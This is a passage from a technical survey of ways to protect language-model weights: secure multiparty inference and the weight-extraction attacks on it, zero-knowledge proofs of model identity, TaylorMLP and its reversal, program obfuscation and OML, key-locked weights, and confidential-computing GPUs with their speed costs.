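If party A breaks the protocol by changing its share from 8 to 9, the shared number changes from 3 to 4, and B cannot detect it. In 2021 Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a malicious client could use this kind of tampering to learn a model's weights in several secure inference protocols. Their attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers. A company that adopted one of these protocols to protect its customers' prompts would have made its weights easier to steal than with a plain API.

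The standard defence attaches a tag to each shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, and the parties hold both the key and the tag only as shares. If the key is 7 and arithmetic is modulo 10, the number 3 has the tag 1, because 3 × 7 = 21. A party that changes the 3 to a 4 would also have to change the tag to 8, and without the key it has a one in ten chance of guessing the right change. With a large modulus, the chance is negligible.

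Muse, the protocol that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built to resist malicious clients, took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long online as a comparable semi-honest protocol and sent 1.4 times as much data. Most of the extra work was in the preparation. For language models, *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports online speeds on BERT and GPT-2 that match or beat those of leading semi-honest systems. But Mosformer divides the work among three parties, and some of the systems it was compared with use only two, so part of its speed may come from that difference. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built LightShark for two parties, using function secret sharing with smaller keys.

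Systems that protect against malicious parties are still rare. Of the 62 papers that Das and colleagues examined, 4 describe such systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties, and 3 are unclear about their assumption.

### Costs in 2026

The figures below are for one pass through the model, which for a text generator produces one token.

| System | Model | Prompt (tokens) | Hardware | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
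| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Fast local link | 10.6 seconds, plus preparation |
| EncFormer | BERT-large, 0.34 billion weights | 128 | One A100 GPU | 1 gigabit/s, 0.3 ms delay | 5.3 minutes |
| EncFormer | BERT-large | 128 | One A100 GPU | 100 megabits/s, 80 ms delay | 20.6 minutes |
| SecMoE | Switch-Base, 7 billion weights | 8 | Two machines with 64 virtual CPUs each | 1 gigabit/s, 0.5 ms delay | 12.1 minutes |
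| SecMoE | Switch-Base | 8 | Two machines with 64 virtual CPUs each | 400 megabits/s, 4 ms delay | 14.7 minutes |

FuseFSS has by far the shortest time, 10.6 seconds, but this excludes generating and delivering the keys. One pass uses up 160 gigabytes of them. The test machines generated these in 6.6 seconds, but a dealer elsewhere would also have to deliver them. At one gigabyte per second, the speed Ma and colleagues assume for a local network, delivery would take 160 seconds, 15 times as long as the computation.

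An ordinary A100 runs BERT-large in about 9 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues estimate that EncFormer is roughly 30,000 times slower overall. They measured the computing time and calculated the network delays from the number of bytes and rounds.

SecMoE handles mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, or experts. Because the choice of expert reveals something about the prompt, Shen and colleagues have the server select the expert's weights under encryption and compute only that expert, without learning which one it is. On the 128-expert version of Switch-Base, this took 12.1 minutes, compared with 32.3 minutes for BumbleBee, an earlier system that ran every expert. A model with 63 times as many weights as a small ordinary model took about 15 times as long to run.

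### Which figures can be compared

The published running times for FuseFSS and EncFormer aren't directly comparable. For BERT-base on a 128-token prompt, FuseFSS takes a projected 3.4 seconds and EncFormer takes 2.1 minutes, a 37-fold difference. Both papers call their network a LAN, but Ma and colleagues assume one gigabyte per second for FuseFSS, while Zhu and colleagues assume one gigabit per second, an eighth as much, for EncFormer. FuseFSS also leaves the weights public, needs two servers that don't collude, and gets its keys in advance.

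To check how common this problem is, Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems on eight points, including what each system protects, against whom, on which kind of model, and which overheads it counts. Only 395 pairs had been tested on a similar kind of model. One pair matched on all eight points, and only because the designers of Euston had reimplemented NEXUS. Even those two papers differ on whether to include the user's own preparation in the total time. The most common mismatch, found in 1,422 pairs, was in the assumed attacker or the number of parties.

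The result depends partly on how strictly one treats missing information. When Das and colleagues assumed that every unreported detail matched, 93 pairs passed, still under 5%.

A comparison within one paper is more reliable if its authors ran both systems. Ma and colleagues ran FuseFSS and its predecessor Sigma on the same machines, and FuseFSS took 10.6 seconds for LLaMA-3.1-8B while Sigma took 12.5. Zhu and colleagues compared EncFormer with earlier hybrids using published times, so its average speedup of 1.3 times over BLB, the best of them, is less certain. To compare EncFormer more fairly with encryption-only designs, they rebuilt it with the same encryption library and approximations. On BERT-base over a fast network, it was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer, but its lead was smaller on slower connections.

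### How far the tests are from frontier size

In 2024, Sigma ran a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 13 billion weights under conventional cryptographic protection. No work in the survey had run a larger dense model this way by 2026, while some public models have more than a trillion weights. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, of which it uses about 2.8 billion for each token. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of it.

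Das and colleagues extrapolated from published measurements to estimate what larger models would need per token:

| System | Arrangement | Measured, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Two servers and a dealer, online time only | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| Puma | Three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
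| BumbleBee | Client and server | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

At 27 minutes per token, an answer of 200 English words would take about five days. Sigma's times again leave out the keys, which would grow to 1.4 terabytes per pass for a 70-billion-weight model. Delivering them over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 20 minutes. The other traffic, 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for a model that size, sets a minimum time that faster processors can't reduce.

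These estimates are rough. The largest projected model is 31 times the size of the largest one tested, and a memory shortage or a change in encryption settings could break the trend. But even if the estimates are off by several times, the method would still be impractical for a frontier model.

### The shuffling shortcut

Because nonlinear layers take most of the time, some designers took them out of the protocol. At each one, the client receives the activations in readable form, applies the function on its own machine and splits the result into secret shares again. This takes two rounds of communication for any function, and Li and colleagues cite speedups of tens of times. *PermLLM* (2024) reports generating a token within 3 seconds over a wide-area network, where earlier MPC systems needed several minutes.

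If the client could read the activations, it could work out the weights, because it would see each linear layer's input and output. Designers first tried limiting the number of queries and adding randomness to the network, but by 2020 other researchers had shown that neither was enough. The next approach was shuffling, in which the parties put each list of activations into a new random order for every query before the client sees it. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it in any order, and the parties restore the original order afterwards.

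The designers argued that nobody could guess the order of the shuffled activations, because a list of 100 has $100!$ possible orders, a number with 158 digits, and the lists in language models are longer. They also found that the shuffled activations had almost no correlation with the originals and that existing attacks didn't work on them.

Li and colleagues recovered close approximations of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, anyway, using a client that followed the protocol throughout. The attack works because shuffling moves numbers without changing them. Suppose a client sees the list (0.31, 2.70, −1.15) after one query and (2.71, −1.15, 0.30) after another. If it knows that the underlying activations were almost the same, it can match the numbers without knowing the original order of either list. A client can't produce such near-copies by changing a word very slightly,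 but the protocol's own rounding adds tiny random errors, which had the same effect.

The client never learned the true order, but it didn't need to, because a model whose weights are consistently rearranged gives the same answers, as with the swapped rows of the toy layer. In most cases, the recovered weights differed from the rearranged originals by between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$.

Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

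| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, after at most 6 minutes of fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The recovered models were clearly worse at first, because small errors add up over many layers, but brief training almost closed the gap. The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimated the cost at about one dollar at ordinary commercial API prices, though a service that runs a cryptographic protocol for every query would probably charge more. Li and colleagues expect the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow, and they did not test any models near frontier size.

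The attack doesn't contradict any proof about MPC. In a full protocol, every activation stays encrypted or split into shares, and the simulator needs only the client's input and answer. If the client also receives shuffled activations, the simulator would need those too. A proof can then show at most that the protocol is as safe as an ideal service that returns shuffled activations with every answer, and nobody had proved that such a service would be safe.

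The count of permutations could not fill this gap, because it measures only the odds against an attacker who guesses an order blindly, not against one who analyzes the shuffled numbers. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about $4\times10^{26}$ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces. Shuffling has also failed to protect users. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* announces an attack on permutation-based schemes that recovers nearly all of a user's input within minutes.

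### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties lets the server choose its input, the model weights, so a company could show auditors one model and then run a cheaper one for customers. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out for a particular answer while keeping the weights secret.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and some random numbers. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that match it. The developer then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, produce that answer.

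The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. In the toy layer, the developer claims that the inputs 3 and 1 give 5 and 6. The checker picks two random numbers, such as 4 and 7, and combines the claimed outputs into $4\cdot5+7\cdot6=62$. Combining the two rows of weights in the same way gives 15 and 17, and applying these to the inputs also gives $15\cdot3+17\cdot1=62$. If the developer had claimed 5 and 7, the outputs would have given 69 instead of 62. A false claim passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, and in arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$ the chance of that is at most $1/p$. Real protocols extend such checks to every layer. They also hide intermediate results like 15 and 17, which would otherwise reveal combinations of the weights.

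Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one full pass through a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The pass itself takes less than a second. In 2025 Qu and colleagues reported that their system, zkGPT, could prove a pass through GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of that model, in under 25 seconds. These times might suit an occasional audit, but not every answer from a busy service.

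A valid proof shows that an answer came from the model the developer committed to, but the customer still needs to know which model that is. If an auditor tested a model, somebody has to confirm that the developer committed to that same model. The proof doesn't show that the model is safe or accurate, or what data the developer trained it on. It doesn't cover answers that came without a proof, and it covers filters and hidden instructions only if the developer includes them in the statement being proved. Proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, so the model they cover may differ slightly from the one that normally runs on GPUs.

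Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof of a model's computation needs the weights in readable form and usually also sees the prompt. A customer who hosts the model could use such a proof to show others that they ran the right model, but the customer would already have the weights.

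## Giving out a model that runs but cannot be read

With homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, the developer or a second host has to take part in every answer. A developer might prefer to hand over a single file that the customer can run alone, on private data, as often as they like. The file would have to contain everything needed to produce the model's answers without letting anyone work out the weights. TaylorMLP tries to do this by rewriting part of the model in a less convenient form, and the evidence that this protects the weights comes from experiments. Cryptographers have studied the same problem for programs in general and have methods with proofs, but so far these can handle only tiny programs.

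### How TaylorMLP rewrites a layer

A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point with a polynomial. For example, SiLU, the nonlinear function in the Llama models, is close to $0.5u+0.25u^2$ when $u$ is near zero.

In each block that TaylorMLP changes, the first weight matrix produces a list of numbers. To each number $z$ in the list, the original model adds a learned constant $b$, then applies the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a weight $w$ from the second matrix. Wang and colleagues pick a reference point $z_0$, halfway between the smallest and largest values of $z$ in a large sample of text. Apart from one additive constant, they release

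$$\Theta_n=\frac{w\cdot \mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!},\qquad n=0,1,\dots,N$$

where $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative of the nonlinear function. The user's computer multiplies each $\Theta_n$ by $(z-z_0)^n$ and adds up the results.

Suppose $w=3$, $b=-1$ and $z_0=1$. With $N=2$, the file contains the coefficients 0, 1.5 and 0.75, but not $w$ or $b$. For $z=1.4$, the user gets $1.5\cdot 0.4+0.75\cdot 0.16=0.72$, and the original layer gives 0.718.

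Every extra term makes the answer more accurate and adds another set of multiplications, which is how the scheme slows the model down. Wang and colleagues measured both effects on Llama-3-8B:

| Highest power, $N$ | Seconds per token | Slowdown | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.031 | none | 44.0% |
| 0 | 0.036 | 1.16 times | 20.7% |
| 2 | 0.068 | 2.19 times | 43.4% |
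| 4 | 0.134 | 4.32 times | 44.0% |
| 8 | 0.324 | 10.45 times | 44.1% |

At $N=2$ the model already reached nearly its full test scores and took only about twice as long. Its longer answers were less polished, and in one example it repeated all the questions before answering them. Even the larger delays are a modest obstacle. They make misuse more expensive but don't prevent it, because a company that runs ten slowed copies on ten processors gets about as many answers per day as it would from one copy at full speed.

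TaylorMLP also leaves most of the model unchanged and readable. In Llama-3-8B, it transformed 1.31 billion weights, about a sixth of the total. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model is useless without the original values of those weights.

### The evidence for secrecy

To support their claim of secrecy, Wang and colleagues simulated two attackers who filled the protected part of the model with random numbers and tried to restore the model's performance by training it. One trained Mistral-7B on questions and answers from ordinary test datasets and reached an average score of 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. The other used distillation on Llama-3-8B and ended with a perplexity of around 260, compared with 12.72 for the original, and a model that answered one prompt by repeating a meaningless word.

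These results are weak evidence. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the retrained Mistral scored 12%, less than half of what blind guessing would give, so the training had probably failed. More importantly, neither attacker used the coefficients, so the experiments do not test whether an attacker could recover the weights from them. They show only that it is hard to replace a sixth of a model from scratch with little data, which would be equally true if the developer had deleted those weights.

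In 2025, Yang and colleagues applied TaylorMLP to six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, then tried to recover the transformed weights from each released file. In every model, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the transformed weights to within 1% of the original values. Most of the recovered weights were much closer than that, and the few failures came from rounding errors. For Llama-2-13B, the largest model, recovery took 571 seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores and no GPU, which they estimated would cost $0.22 at cloud prices.

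Yang and colleagues tested models from the OPT and Llama-2 families rather than the three that Wang and colleagues had tested. They measured errors in the weights but did not report how well the recovered models performed. Neither limitation should reassure a developer much, because the weakness is in the formula itself.

TaylorMLP has no secret key. The nonlinear function and the formula for the coefficients are public, so the only unknowns are the weights and constants. With $N=8$, the file contains nine coefficients for each weight, all calculated from that weight and one constant, which is far more than enough to determine both. Each coefficient also depends on only one weight, so an attacker has to solve billions of small problems rather than one large one. A larger model adds more of these problems but doesn't make any of them harder. TaylorMLP also lacks the random errors that make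 Learning with Errors hard, because they would make the model's answers less accurate.

The scheme's two purposes, hiding the weights and slowing the model, also conflict. To slow the model further, a developer has to add terms and publish another number about the same weights with each one.

### An ideal that no general method can reach

Cryptographers call the general problem program obfuscation. An obfuscator takes a program and produces another that gives the same output for every input but is supposed to be unintelligible. The most ambitious definition, virtual black-box security, requires that someone who holds the obfuscated program can learn no more from it than from the sealed machine described earlier, which only returns an output for each input.

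In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses a program built to defeat any disguise. Imagine a program that contains a long random password and a long random reply, and does two things:

- If the user types the password, it gives the reply.
- If the user submits another program, it runs that program on the password, and if the result is the right reply, it prints all its secrets.

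Someone who can only send inputs to this program has almost no chance of guessing the password, and so can't write a program that passes the check. But someone who holds a copy, however scrambled, can submit the copy to itself. The copy passes because an obfuscated program has to work like the original, so it gives the right reply to the password and then outputs all the secrets. This sketch ignores the fact that a circuit with a fixed number of inputs can't take in its own full description. Barak and colleagues overcame this problem with a form of encryption that lets the program check a copy piece by piece.

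No language model works like this program, and the theorem leaves open whether some method could give neural networks virtual black-box security. But no general-purpose obfuscator can provide that security for every program, so a developer can't rely on one to protect a model. Anyone who claims this protection for a model has to prove it for that kind of model.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

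Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). In the definition given by Hsieh (2025), it concerns pairs of circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. For any such pair, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

$$iO(C_0)\;\approx\;iO(C_1)$$

The toy model and its row-swapped twin form such a pair. If the developer obfuscates one of them, the user can't tell which. This is the indistinguishability game from earlier, repaired by requiring the two models to agree on every input.

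A method could satisfy this definition while leaving the weights readable, because the definition does not mention hiding anything inside a program. For example, an obfuscator might replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing. The toy model and its twin would then turn into the same program, so nobody could tell them apart. Finding that program would take an impractically long time, but the definition allows it to be an ordinary, readable neural network.

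Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient iO method is the best possible obfuscator, meaning that its output reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. If any obfuscated version of a language model hides the weights, then iO hides them too, provided that the developer first pads the model to the size of that version. The developer doesn't need to know what that version looks like, but does need some reason to believe that it exists. No such version exists for the single toy layer, because two queries are enough to recover its weights.

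Even perfect obfuscation leaves the user with a complete working model. They can copy the file, give it to others and collect as many answers as they like for distillation. iO might prevent them from reading the weights or altering them, for instance to remove safeguards.

### A construction and its assumptions

Until 2020, every proposal for iO relied on new and doubtful assumptions, and attackers had broken many of them, including several based on the multilinear maps mentioned earlier. Jain, Lin and Sahai then published a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

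- Learning with Errors is hard.
- A related problem, Learning Parity with Noise over large numbers, is hard. Here most of the equations are exactly right, and a few are completely wrong.
- On certain elliptic curves, nobody can distinguish a point made by combining two hidden numbers from a random point.
- A very simple generator can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each bit of its output depends on only a few bits of the input.

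All four assumptions have to hold against attackers with much more computing time than the usual definitions allow. In 2022 the same three researchers removed the need for one of them, Learning with Errors. The elliptic-curve assumption remained, and a large quantum computer would break it with Shor's 1994 algorithm. As with encrypted weights, the customer could keep the file until such a computer exists.

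Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the theoretical advance amazing but "not even remotely close to being practical". He expected simple calculations to take several days and to need enormous blocks of code.

### How large a program can anyone obfuscate?

Implementations have had to leave out parts of the theory to run at all. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) built a simplified version of an early obfuscator. To keep it feasible, they dropped a protection against one class of attacks, so the obfuscator could handle only programs that read each input bit once.

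The most active recent effort is Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter that interviewed the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-line table could list all its outputs. In Suegami (2025), *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the team acknowledged that its implementation encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, supported only part of the necessary arithmetic, and used settings that might not be as secure as assumed. A complete version would presumably be slower.

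The team has since improved its theoretical design. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes a replacement for one expensive step and estimates that it makes that step at least $2^{118}$ times faster. The paper also estimates that the new step accounts for less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the total time needed to run an obfuscated program. Even if the new step took only one operation, the other steps would bring the total to more than $10^{33}$ operations, which would take a supercomputer performing $10^{18}$ operations per second over 30 million years. The design also relies on newer assumptions, including one that the team introduced itself.

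The team planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. *Machina iO*, the roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that runs the project, calls this the "First practical iO beyond lookup-table scale". Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues still judged the overhead of iO too large even for their own small circuits in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (June 2026). They built their signature scheme without obfuscation, although it needs obfuscation to be secure.

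A language model is far larger than any of these programs. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits and a 128-token prompt has 2,176 input bits. Producing one token of the answer takes about 8 billion multiplications, each needing hundreds of logic gates or more. That makes trillions of gates, far more than anyone can yet obfuscate.

### Models that run only with permission

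A developer may care less about hiding the weights than about controlling each use. *OML* defines a model that takes two inputs, a prompt $x$ and a permission $p_x$. The owner creates the permission from a short fingerprint of the prompt and a secret key, so the user doesn't have to show the owner the prompt itself. Writing $M$ for the original model and $M_{\text{oml}}$ for the released one, the definition requires

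$$d\big(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p_x),M(x)\big)\le\varepsilon_{\text{utility}},\qquad d\big(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p),M(x)\big)>\varepsilon_{\text{robust}}\ \text{ for any invalid } p$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two answers and $\varepsilon_{\text{robust}}$ is larger than $\varepsilon_{\text{utility}}$. With permission the answers are nearly the original ones, and without it they are noticeably worse. A further condition limits the extra computing time.

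A program that checks the permission before running the model is easy to write, but a user who has the whole program can delete the check. *OML* therefore requires the check to be so entangled with the model's computation that removing it would destroy the model's abilities.

The paper includes a theorem that iO and an unforgeable digital signature for the permissions would together be enough to build such a model. The released program contains only the public half of the signature key, so a user could make a valid permission only by forging a signature.

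The argument about extracting the model is much looser. It relies on iO making the obfuscated program look like an equivalent one in which nobody can separate the check from the model. But it assumes that such a program exists, which is what a developer would want proved. A more convincing proof might compare the obfuscated program with one that contains no model and always returns noise, but iO's guarantee doesn't cover that pair because they aren't equivalent. Every prompt has a valid permission, even if the user can't find it, and the two programs would respond to it differently.

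Another theorem in *OML* concerns how many permitted answers an owner can safely allow. An imitator with unlimited computing time can reach an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random answers. Here $d$ measures how flexible the family of possible models is, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. If $d$ were 8 billion, $C$ were 1 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the formula would give about 800 billion answers. The paper concludes that owners have to stay below a limit of this form. That is necessary but may be far from sufficient, because the theorem shows how many answers are enough for an imitator, not how many an imitator needs. The distillation campaigns described earlier collected between 16 and 151 million exchanges.

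### What the practical versions of OML provide

*OML* gives precise definitions but does not prove that any of its practical constructions meets them at the scale of a large language model. Ordinary software obfuscation, which scrambles a program's structure and adds false branches, adds little overhead and is available now, but the paper acknowledges that a dedicated team would eventually defeat it. The paper also proposes homomorphic encryption, with the owner decrypting only those answers that have a permission. It calls this construction perfectly secure, but the drawbacks are the same as in the earlier arrangement, where the host holds encrypted weights.

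OML 1.0, the version that its designers built, is meant to detect unauthorised use rather than prevent it. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give secret responses to certain secret prompts. A company that wants to offer the model to the public deposits money and promises to request permission for each use. Inspectors pose as customers and send the secret prompts. If the service gives a secret response and there is no record of permission for that use, the company loses some or all of its deposit.

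If a company runs a share $\alpha$ of its queries without getting permission, the chance that $n$ independent inspections all miss it is $(1-\alpha)^n$. If it skips permission for 10% of queries, 50 inspections would all miss it only about 0.5% of the time. In tests on a model with about 7 billion weights, the designers could embed around 1,000 secret pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 pairs, at least half typically survived fine-tuning on ordinary data.

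This might work for a business that serves the public and has money at stake. But the customer receives readable weights that run without permission, so OML 1.0 does not meet the paper's own definition of a controlled model. Inspectors also can't query a service they can't reach, such as a model that a government runs only inside its own ministries, and a thief would not have paid a deposit. Inspections also use up the secret pairs, because a company that learns a secret prompt can block it. The designers say that proving ownership without revealing the pairs is an open problem.

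### Weights locked with a key

Other researchers have tried to make the weights useless without a key. In 2020 Alam and colleagues proposed Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight with its own key, derived from one master key. The small image classifiers they tested worked normally with the right master key and did no better than guessing with the wrong one. Decrypting the weights more than doubled the time per prediction.

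To save this time, some designs lock only a small part of the model. Xue and colleagues (2021) altered between 23 and 48 carefully chosen weights in networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of them, which cut accuracy by more than 80%. A user with the key can undo the changes almost instantly. Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) trained networks in which a key decides whether certain neurons flip the sign of their input. Special hardware applies the key, and the wrong key reduced accuracy by 70 to 80%.

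Locks of this kind leave a thief with a damaged model that may be easy to repair. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, retraining with stolen data brought accuracy back to 56–64%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a small fraction of the original training data was enough to restore high accuracy. All these tests used small image classifiers, and a language model might be harder or easier to repair. Ordinary encryption of the whole file is the better choice against someone who steals only the file, because it leaves them no readable weights to repair.

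None of these locks protects the weights from a customer who is allowed to run the model. An ordinary processor can multiply an input by a weight only if the weight is in readable form, so the customer's machine needs the key, and its memory at some point contains the decrypted weights. Decrypting one layer at a time and erasing it afterwards adds little protection, because every layer still passes through memory each time the model produces a token. A customer who owns the machine can copy the weights from its memory, or copy the key and decrypt the whole file.

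## Trusted hardware

Chip makers designed the trusted execution environment (TEE) to stop a machine's owner from copying decrypted weights or keys out of memory. The model runs inside the TEE on unencrypted numbers, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation make a model thousands of times slower, while a TEE on recent hardware can slow it by as little as a few percent. A TEE's weakness is that it depends on how physical chips behave, and the person trying to steal the weights may own the chips.

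### From an encrypted file to an answer

The developer encrypts the weights with standard encryption, sends the file to the host and keeps the key on its own server. The host can copy the file but can't use it without the key. Before releasing the key, the developer needs evidence that the machine requesting it will keep both the key and the weights away from the host.

The process begins on the CPU. Recent server CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. At launch, the hardware also measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character.

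Language models do nearly all their arithmetic on GPUs, so the GPUs need protection too. NVIDIA added it in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works by intercepting the traffic between the H100 and its driver software. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It then blocks the host from a protected region of its memory and hides most of its control registers, which an administrator could otherwise read and change. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register addresses from the host, 7.94% returned a nonzero value with the protection off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. NVIDIA has not publicly explained what all of those 1,042 addresses do.

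The virtual machine and the GPU next agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. They use these keys to protect the data they send each other over the machine's ordinary wiring.

The next step, attestation, checks signed evidence from the GPU and the CPU. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this one and from measurements of its firmware, then uses the second key to sign a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The CPU provides a similar signed statement about the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the virtual machine can receive the key to the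 weights once all this evidence passes the checks. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory, encrypts them again with one of the session keys, and places them in a bounce buffer, which is unprotected memory that the GPU can access. The GPU copies them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into its protected region. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second over this route, so the 16 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B would take less than two seconds. After that the weights stay on the GPU, which multiplies them by the activations just as it would without protection. Prompts and answers travel through the same kind of encrypted buffer. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU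 wipes its memory and destroys the session keys.

### What the developer has to trust

With attestation, the developer no longer has to take the host's word for which software is running, but still has to trust:

- the chip makers, who design the protections, install the secret keys and run the services that list revoked certificates and correct measurements
- the firmware, most of which outsiders can't inspect because NVIDIA embeds it in the GPU or distributes it only in compiled form
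- the software inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, the GPU driver and the program that runs the model
- whoever has physical custody of the machine, as far as the chips can't withstand tampering.

A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the program that runs the model has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, attestation will still succeed, because the machine is running the expected program.

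The GPU's protections depend on the CPU's. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine on the CPU holds all the sensitive data before passing it on and has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protections too. They cite twelve papers since 2022 that report flaws in these virtual machines, eight in AMD's version and four in Intel's. The chip makers have to fix such flaws by updating firmware and microcode. Attestation lets a developer refuse to send the key to a machine with outdated firmware.

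Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and an H100. The GPU and its driver encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the accompanying information readable, so a host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers also revealed something about their size. None of these leaks exposed weights, but the researchers couldn't assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

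The customer, too, has to trust everything on the list, plus the developer who supplied the software. A foreign ministry may find the chip makers hardest to trust, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

### The price in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran models on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200s, data-centre GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. They compared runs with confidential mode on and off and changed nothing else.

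| Task | GPUs | Software | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Generating text, Qwen3-8B | 1 | Stock | 34–39% |
| Generating text, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 | Patched | 1.5% |
| Generating text, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched | About 3% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Tuned | 10–13% |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Tuned | 24% more time per step |

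Almost none of this comes from the arithmetic. The CPU has to send the GPU a stream of small tasks, and in confidential mode each of them travels over an encrypted channel. Sending one task took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. In one common setup, producing the next token for eight users at once took about 185 tasks, so the extra time was roughly

$$185\times 12\ \mu\text{s}\approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

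The whole step had taken only 4.5 milliseconds before, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Software that submits the tasks in bundles avoids most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the increase in time per step from 141% to 4%.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the CPU, but in confidential mode the stock version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, made the GPU wait for the copy to finish. A patch that stops the copying from holding up the GPU removed nearly all of the loss. A company that switches on confidential mode without changing its software could therefore conclude that the protection itself reduces its capacity by a third.

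Using several GPUs causes a further loss of performance that patches can't remove. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them, and encrypting this traffic reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11 to 18%. Processing a prompt involves much more of this traffic than generating each further token, so the loss is smaller for longer answers. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Training loses more because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

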